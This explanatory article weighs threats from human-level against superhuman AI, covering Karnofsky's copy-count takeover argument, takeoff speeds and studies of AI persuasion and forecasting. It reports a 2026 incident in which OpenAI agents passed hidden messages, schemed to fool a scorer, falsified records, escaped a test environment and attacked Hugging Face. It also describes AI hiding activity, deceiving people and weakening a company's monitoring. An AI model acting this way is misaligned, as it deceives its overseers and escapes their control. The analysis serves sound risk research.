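# Human-Level and Superhuman AI: How Their Threats Differ and How Quickly One Could Become the Other

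## What "human-level" and "superhuman" mean, and what is in dispute

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly distinguish two stages of its development. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work about as well as a competent person. Superhuman AI does such work better than the best humans. The gravest danger under discussion is human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction. People disagree about whether both stages carry that danger and about how long it would take to get from one to the other.

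Some people argue that human-level AI is the lesser threat because humanity has long experience of dealing with minds of human ability, and that serious worry should wait for AI that is better than people. Others reply that the step between the two may be small. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who asked how likely AI would be to cross "the entire vast gap from amoeba to village idiot" and then stop at human genius. Some also cite test results. For example, *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on existential risk, treats the rise in US medical licensing exam scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two successive OpenAI systems, as a sign of rapid progress.

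### The reassurance as an argument

Written out, the reassurance has three premises:

1. Humanity could withstand human-level AI.
2. Humanity perhaps could not withstand superhuman AI.
3. A usable stretch of time lies between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of superhuman AI.

The conclusion is that human-level AI would come as a warning, with time left to act on it. People who offer this reassurance often leave premise 3 unstated, but the argument needs it. If the interval lasted only an afternoon, the manageable stage would end before anyone could respond. The interval must also be "usable", because even a year would be of little value if nobody could do anything helpful in it.

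A related argument appears in the academic literature. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that critics of the existential-risk view make in the popular press, including one they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. As the name suggests, it relies on people having chances to step in before a disaster, so it too depends on time.

People who give the "small step" reply deny premise 3 and need not dispute the other two. They may even grant that human-level AI would be harmless. Another reply is to deny premise 1, on the grounds that AI might endanger humanity without exceeding human ability, for instance by running as a great many copies at once. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this second reply when it calls superintelligence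 "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. The takeover scenario in the book, however, starts from AI that is slightly smarter than humans, so it counts against premise 1 only if one considers such AI roughly human-level.

The two replies need different evidence and would have different consequences. Exam scores don't show whether humanity could withstand human-level AI, and an account of the harm that many copies of an AI with ordinary ability might do doesn't show how soon better systems would follow. If premise 1 is false, the danger begins when human-level AI arrives, and a long interval afterwards is much less reassuring.

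Premise 2 draws on an argument that Swoboda and colleagues lay out in steps. It is hard to specify what an AI system should do. A system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal. It might then improve its own abilities, become far more capable than people, and counter every attempt to correct it. The last step, at which people can no longer regain control, assumes superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues contrast this with accidents and deliberate misuse, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, which do not require the AI to be generally capable.

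### Language models, training compute and benchmarks

Most of the evidence in this debate concerns language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can use this ability to answer questions, write prose or produce computer code. It gains these skills through a training process that adjusts its internal numbers, typically billions of them, to improve its output, rather than from developers writing the skills in by hand.

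Training compute is the amount of calculation that this process uses. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Most of this growth came about because each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year before, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers have also found ways to reach the same performance with less calculation. Genewein and colleagues put this gain, known as algorithmic efficiency, at about threefold a year. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the product is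 more so.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much ability a given amount of compute produces. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and it lets people compare one system with another or with human test-takers. A licensing exam can serve as one. A system that scores well may still do less well at the work the test is meant to represent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes two further weaknesses. Test questions sometimes leak into the training data, and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A saturated test can show that a system has caught up with people, but it is a poor measure of how far the system has surpassed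 them.

### Human level: which human, and at what price

The phrase "human-level" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans the machine is being compared with. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of expert opinion, used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, reports that later surveys used the same term in a much stricter sense, requiring that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues collect further definitions, which differ considerably in how capable a machine must be.

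| Definition | Human yardstick | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, in Müller and Bostrom's wording | A typical person | Most professions |
| Cognitive capability equivalence | A well-educated adult | Ten core domains of cognition |
| AGI in OpenAI's founding charter | "Human level", with no person specified | Most economically valuable work |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
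| High-level machine intelligence, in the wording that AI Impacts records | Human workers, at lower cost | Every task |

The choice of definition can move the expected date by years or even decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". They interpret the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the 69-year gap among the effects of question wording. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions, the community's median in early 2026 was about 2033. Some of the spread in these dates reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from people forecasting different things.

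Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the later moment when people use it widely. The interval in premise 3 starts at the earlier moment, so the public could learn of human-level AI after part of that interval has passed.

Definitions of human-level AI can also depend on price. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguishes a machine that can reproduce human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that can do it for what a human costs, and she thinks the first could plausibly come years before the second. According to AI Impacts, a single very expensive system is enough to raise the question of whether AI would seize resources or cause destruction, but replacing workers across the economy, or using large numbers of AI systems to research better AI, requires a system at roughly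 a human price. Premise 1 therefore has to hold as soon as the expensive system exists, while the processes that might shorten the interval in premise 3 may not begin until the cheaper one does.

The wait would depend on the system's initial cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that initially cost a thousand times as much as a person would match the person's cost in about five years, and one that cost ten times as much would do so in under two. AI Impacts is wary of such inferences, partly because an early system might also be much slower than a person.

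### The uneven capability profile

Grace also points out that an AI system's skills develop at different rates, so by the time the slowest reaches human level, the others will be well past it. If someone had built a human-level AI in 2015, she notes, it would have been far better than people at arithmetic. A machine at least as good as a human at everything would therefore be what most people would call extremely superhuman, although "human-level" suggests an even match.

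One could instead call a machine human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, even if it has some superhuman talents and lacks some skills. AI Impacts finds this hard to define usefully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that measure a microscope might qualify.

Existing systems show this pattern. Sarma and colleagues describe a test, published by Dan Hendrycks and others in October 2025, that adapts the methods of human intelligence testing to AI. It scores a system against a well-educated adult in ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5's abilities were highly uneven, so its score does not mean it was like a person with a little over half the usual ability. It had critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory, yet it could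 recite from more textbooks than any human reader. AI systems have since improved further in their areas of strength. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements from 2026 includes an AI-constructed proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

It is safest to apply "superhuman" to a specific task. A chess program that beats the best human players is superhuman at chess, even if it can do nothing else. A system is generally superhuman when it outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI may become superhuman at some tasks long before it is generally superhuman, and in the meantime "human-level" may be a poor description of its overall ability.

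### Superintelligence and takeoff

Superintelligence means more than superhuman ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the vocabulary, uses the word for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. According to *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, superhuman AI may be only mildly smarter than top humans and may still lose to them at a few tasks, whereas neither individuals nor real-world groups of humans could compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. Genewein and colleagues also use groups as the benchmark, describing superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, though not omnipotent. Since organisations can do a great deal that no individual can, this sets a higher threshold, and the same course of progress would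 take longer to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Under Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, their overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The notes compare the three types to a baker who bakes a cake faster, one who bakes more cakes, and one who bakes better cakes.

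The forms suit different tasks. Someone looking for a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would speed up the search much less. Collective intelligence works best on tasks that can be split into parts. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually be used to build the others.

Neither speed nor collective superintelligence requires thoughts that a human could not have had. Human-level AI might qualify if it ran fast enough, or if enough systems worked together and were well organised. So the border between the AI of premise 1 and the AI of premise 2 depends on both how clever any one system is and how much hardware is available.

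Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and he classifies takeoffs by how long they take. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, he counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Other writers use these labels differently, so giving the number of months or years is more informative. Some call a takeoff of a few years slow because people would see it happening, while others call it fast because institutions would struggle to respond.

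A fast takeoff would make premise 3 false for nearly any purpose, since only preparations already in place could help. In a slow takeoff, laws, institutions and research would have time to adapt, so the premise would be true. A moderate takeoff is harder to judge because it could take three months or eight years, and whether either interval is usable depends on what people could get done in it.

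## How dangerous AI could be without exceeding human ability

Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that anyone who can run one human-level AI system can probably run a very large number of them. The claim that humanity could withstand human-level AI (premise 1 of the reassurance) is most convincing if one pictures a single machine with the abilities of a single person, and he considers that picture misleading. Karnofsky thinks superintelligence would be dangerous too, but he argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, once they rivalled it in numbers and resources. He doesn't address why AI systems might act against people, only whether they would succeed.

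### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company develops an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training the system takes far more computation than running it, so once training is over, the company can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

The company would have good reason to do so, since the copies could do paid work. Their earnings would buy hardware to run more copies, and some copies could look for ways to run more on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions. If each had the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader, their combined output might match that of the human economy.

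Karnofsky doubts that switching off computers would stop hostile AI systems, though he accepts that it would make things harder for them. He expects them to behave well while they are weak, much as people before a revolution mostly avoid hopeless attacks on their government. Meanwhile, companies would spread them through the economy for profit, and might give them control of robots and military drones. The systems would still need somewhere to operate that people could not easily shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines while appearing to work normally. From such a base they could make money, develop weapons and build up military equipment until they were strong enough to win.

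He calls these details speculative. His argument rests on the more general claim that a coordinated population of this size, with human skills, would find a way round any particular defence. He compares this population to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Karnofsky also doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few copies if plenty of other hardware were available, a situation he describes in Carl Shulman's words as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One copy that broke into some servers could duplicate itself, earn money and rent more.

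### How many copies the hardware could run

Karnofsky bases his numbers on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has estimated how much computation human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the calculation is:

- One copy for one year: 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 3.15 × 10²¹ operations
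- Number of copies: 10³⁰ ÷ (3.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 320 million

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million, which is over a thousand times Google's workforce and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once would depend on how long training took. If it took three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, because they could do in three months the computing that the calculation above spreads over a year.

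Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in Cotra's report. Substituting that estimate alone would cut the total to about 32 million copies. He says using all her central estimates would increase the total, although they would also imply a later date.

Newer estimates start from hardware that already exists. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, released by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2025, compares the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day with the amount that corresponds to a day of human work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day with GPT-5.

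It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day's work. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two approaches and estimates a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

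In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same method with rounder numbers. They assume that OpenAI can generate 10¹³ tokens a day and, based on tests of AI systems on AI research tasks, that a day of research takes 5 × 10⁵ tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for a factor of ten in either direction.

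These estimates show how many human-level workers OpenAI would have if a human-level system needed about as much computation to run as a current one. OpenAI does not have these workers yet, because current systems cannot do many of the things that people do. The first human-level system might also need much more computation. If it needed a hundred times as much, 20 million researchers would become 200,000, which is still a very large research staff but would hardly rival humanity.

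Such a shortfall might not last long. Figures in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* suggest that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If OpenAI devoted a constant share of its spending to running a system of fixed ability, the number of copies it could run would grow about 39-fold a year, making up a hundredfold shortfall in roughly 15 months. It is far from certain that either trend would continue, or that the fall in cost would apply to a system that did the full range of human work.

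Even 7 million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But they would be well under 1 percent of the world's working-age population, so Karnofsky's argument would depend heavily on how fast the copies could add to their numbers and resources.

### From numbers to power

Critics of the 2036 scenario doubt that such a workforce could become productive so quickly. A manager who suddenly gained a million new staff would have to divide up the work, prevent duplication and check the results. Many inventions also earn little until someone has built and tested them, obtained approval and found customers. If competitors developed human-level AI a year or two later, the first company might lose its lead before most of its projects had made money.

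Governments might also intervene well before 2036. A state that expected a rival to develop powerful AI first could try to steal the technology, cut off the rival's supply of chips or even attack its data centres. It would probably want to use its own AI for military work and surveillance as well as for science. The prospect of such intervention makes Karnofsky's picture of steady commercial growth less likely, but intervention would not necessarily reduce the danger. Governments might protect their AI research in fortified sites with independent power supplies, which would provide the secure base that hostile AI systems would otherwise have to obtain by stealth.

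Another objection is that AI depends on physical infrastructure that people run. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that software can spread almost instantly, whereas workers in factories have to build each robot. Data centres also need electricity, repairs and new chips. AI systems that killed or alienated the people who provide these things would soon stop working.

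Karnofsky replies that AI systems could hire or deceive people, operate robots remotely, and leave humans to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful. This explains how they might survive for a time, but they would still need to replace human labour, or keep control of it, before a permanent takeover. Of all the objections, this one gives the best reason to think that a takeover by human-level AI would be slow, which would give people more time to discover it.

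The argument also assumes that the copies would work together. If many companies and governments had AI, some systems might help defend people against others. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AI systems would not help if their goals differed from ours and they were willing to coordinate, but whether they would be willing is the point in dispute. Copies of one system would probably be good at predicting each other's behaviour, but they would not necessarily share a purpose. Two copies working for competing companies would oppose each other if they followed their instructions.

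Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs. But he says civil wars have warning signs too, and the people in them can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

### Why "human-level" may be the wrong threshold

Karnofsky's scenario begins with a system that can do everything a remote worker can. Others think AI could be dangerous with fewer abilities, because it would need only those that a particular attack requires. A system might be able to break into computers or design a pathogen while remaining worse than most people at many ordinary tasks that the attack doesn't involve.

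AI may not need the skills that people use for the same job. Go programs that could beat the best players in a normal game had a weakness that much less skilled players could exploit. When chess programs first beat the best human players, they probably still had poorer intuition about the game, but they made up for it by examining far more moves. An AI system might similarly compensate for poor judgement in research by testing a very large number of ideas.

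The harm a narrow ability could do depends partly on how fast people can respond. Chan and colleagues suggest that in computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. They also note that if AI surpassed people in only a few fields at first, society would have more time to respond.

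This argument applies more clearly to serious attacks than to a takeover. One dangerous ability may be enough to cause a disaster, but taking and keeping control of the world would require several, including the ability to remain undetected and to secure physical resources. Lacking any one of these could hold a system back, however good it was at the rest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The systems were agents, which can carry out long tasks by operating computers themselves. OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities.

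OpenAI later invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the findings for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave each other messages in internal software they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

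The agents' aim was surprisingly narrow. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any of the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to inspect their working and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer and how to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have received full marks simply by submitting the answers.

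Their organisation was more impressive. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents shared tools, divided large projects into parts and developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Once the attack began to succeed, over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in.

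Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, even if it had run for a very long time. This supports Karnofsky's central idea that greater numbers can make AI more dangerous even if no individual system becomes more intelligent. His assumption about coordination is also less speculative now, because agents with different tasks helped each other even when this did not improve their own scores.

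The incident provides limited evidence about whether AI agents share goals. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so it reveals little about whether systems from competing companies would cooperate. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some circumstances, which may explain part of their behaviour. Some agents came into conflict with others or impersonated them, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* includes the reasoning of one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join.

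The incident gives mixed evidence about whether people would notice in time. On 4 July, agents' activity had already made the internal software fail. OpenAI investigated, erased the messages that agents had left there and approved new tests on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

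Hugging Face, on the other hand, did notice. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that the security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attack. Their large numbers made the agents more capable but also easier to detect.

Future agents might be harder to detect. At least 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, which agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones.

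Developers can also notice a problem and fail to stop it promptly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected another agent's escape from its test environment within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two more hours. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

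The independent investigation has its own weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They found mistakes in this analysis and warn that it may exaggerate how well the agents under investigation coordinated. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although it did not pay the investigators.

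### What the incident implies about takeover

The attack fell far short of a takeover. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and most stopped running on 12 July, probably because of an outside process. The incident is therefore no evidence that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, let alone obtained their own hardware and power.

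People who know the case well disagree about its significance. Cotra, one of the investigators, whose earlier estimates Karnofsky used, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgement about how far AI behaviour has changed, not a 50 percent chance of takeover. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, considers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame adds that this is his personal assessment and that the incident gives no rate from which to calculate the risk of a future catastrophe.

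Cotra worries that AI agents will probably be able to establish a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company within about six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models while people continued to supply the hardware. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might gain control of it, and governments and armed forces might by then depend on its systems. This scenario addresses AI's physical dependence on people better than a sudden revolt would, but it relies on increasingly capable models joining the original agents. The danger could therefore begin with AI of roughly human ability, but the takeover might succeed only after AI had become considerably more capable.

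## What capability above the human level would add to the threat

Premise 2 of the reassurance, that humanity perhaps could not withstand superhuman AI, rests on the assumption that greater ability would be dangerous in itself. Human-level AI could already run fast and in many copies, so testing this assumption means comparing two populations of AI systems with the same size, speed and access to the world. One thinks about as well as good human professionals, and the other thinks much better than anyone. The second population might find strategies and technologies that people would miss, and do work that people could not check. It might also put itself, or whoever controlled it, so far ahead that nobody else could restrain them.

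### Finding what people would miss

A larger workforce can try more ideas, but a better thinker may choose better ones or see a possibility nobody had considered. Chan and colleagues suggest that rapid AI progress could bring forward technologies such as large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing by years or decades. They count this as a benefit, but a group that had such a technology first could presumably also use it to make weapons.

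The best evidence that AI can find what people have missed comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but doesn't think they show that AI can invent new concepts. He illustrates the difference with the nineteenth-century mathematicians Abel and Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, while Abel's proof is now almost forgotten.

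This distinction matters less for the threat than for mathematics. Someone trying to get past a rival's defences already has a well-defined problem, and a solution that offered no insight would still work. It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes result came from good thinking. According to Klainerman, OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 agents, so their number may have contributed a great deal.

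### Work that overseers cannot check

A competent reviewer could in principle check any single piece of work by human-level AI, even if there was too much to check all of it. Hiring more reviewers might not help with superhuman work, because none of them would understand it. Chan and colleagues add that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose both the expertise to find problems and the opportunity to look for them. A system with aims of its own might then corrupt the development of its successors. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem.

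Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A programmer can measure whether new code runs faster without knowing how to write it. But some human work is already hard to check, such as the proof about the stability of black holes that Klainerman worked on, which runs to well over two thousand pages. Checking is harder still when results arrive late. A plan for a company or an army may take years to succeed or fail, and by then people have acted on it.

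In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra suggests that human chief executives might remain in charge only on paper, because every competing company lets AI make its decisions. Narayanan agrees that business is moving in this direction, but he expects the change to take decades and is not sure it's a safety risk. If Cotra is right, AI could gain control of companies without seizing it. People would hand over control because the AI's advice was good, and they would be poorly placed to notice if it stopped serving their interests.

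### A lead too wide for others to counter

Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Superhuman AI might turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, giving rivals even more reason to act first. Within a country, someone with secret access to the best system might use it to influence important decision-makers.

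All of this requires that others lack equally good AI. Narayanan doubts that an AI system could be reliably good at running a company, since success depends on having an edge over competitors, who could use the same system. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, makes a similar point about the whole industry in a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). He claims that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues also accept that this spread could help preserve checks on power. It would help less if AI were improving so fast that a rival a few months behind had a much weaker system.

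### How much better than people it is possible to be

A task's headroom is how far performance can exceed that of the best human. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can already force a draw. Chess has a lot, as computers have shown. If the skills that bring power have little headroom, superhuman AI would add little to the threat from human-level AI.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that few real-world tasks resemble chess. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they say many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that would remain however well one thought, because the outcome depends partly on chance. They believe people are already close to this limit in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained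 people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their comparison is particularly with teams of people using simple automated tools, which are harder to beat than one unaided expert.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's dismissal of superintelligence. According to a reader's paraphrase on the project's blog, one of its arguments is that people in every field have hailed some genius as the limit of human potential, only for a greater one to come along. This is a good reason to distrust claims that people have reached a limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. Results from 2026 allow a more direct test of both of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples.

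### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The researchers measured persuasion by how much further a group moved towards the proposal than the control group.

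The human persuaders were carefully selected or well prepared. The "selected" laypeople had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. Most of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

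| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. By that measure, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching therefore seems to have narrowed the gap, although the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

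The reason for AI's lead bears most on premise 2. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. AI was superhuman at the task mainly because it could deliver so much information. Under those limits, it was only as good as a very good human, as one would expect from fast human-level AI.

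The claims did not have to be true. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People who supervise AI by talking to it may also struggle to tell when its claims are false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. This experiment comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because donating meant giving up money, but the amount was very small. None of the experiments involved persuading people to do something seriously harmful to themselves, or included a human team with automated tools. The results therefore don't refute their exact prediction,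 but they do refute the broader idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least for text conversations between strangers.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A campaign to change public opinion would probably have to reach people repeatedly, so access to an audience would matter at least as much as persuasive skill. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block such attempts the way spam filters block unwanted email. By contrast, an attacker trying to persuade an employee to reveal a password needs only one successful conversation.

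### AI in forecasting tournaments

Humans and AI systems are closer in forecasting. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which both answer about fifty questions on matters such as elections and wars. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Luck plays a large part in such a short contest. When Astral Codex Ten's post appeared, partway through the summer tournament, Preseen's system was about 40th, and only two of the ten best-placed humans from spring were in the top ten again.

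In a longer comparison on Metaculus, professional forecasters scored about 36 points. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best AI systems had reached about 31, after allowing for software that guides a general-purpose model through the research. AI has been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate it would match the professionals in roughly six months. In a separate contest on financial questions, Preseen's system has already beaten every human entrant.

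These results don't yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept that AI will match the best people. A clear AI lead over those people on geopolitical questions would count against them if it kept growing. Astral Codex Ten, which generally disagrees with them, admits it has found no decisive refutation and expects the next year or two to settle the matter. Another discussion on the site compares the problem to weather forecasting. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day six months from now, but six-day forecasts have become much better since 1990. Forecasting certainly has a limit, but it could be close to the best human performance or far beyond it.

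AI forecasters can make a difference without being more accurate than people, because they are faster and cheaper. The company FutureSearch let Astral Codex Ten try a system that consulted 212 sources and produced a forecast in five minutes for $8. An expert human team might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. An organisation planning an attack or a takeover could use such a system to compare thousands of options.

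### Knowledge that has to wait for experiments

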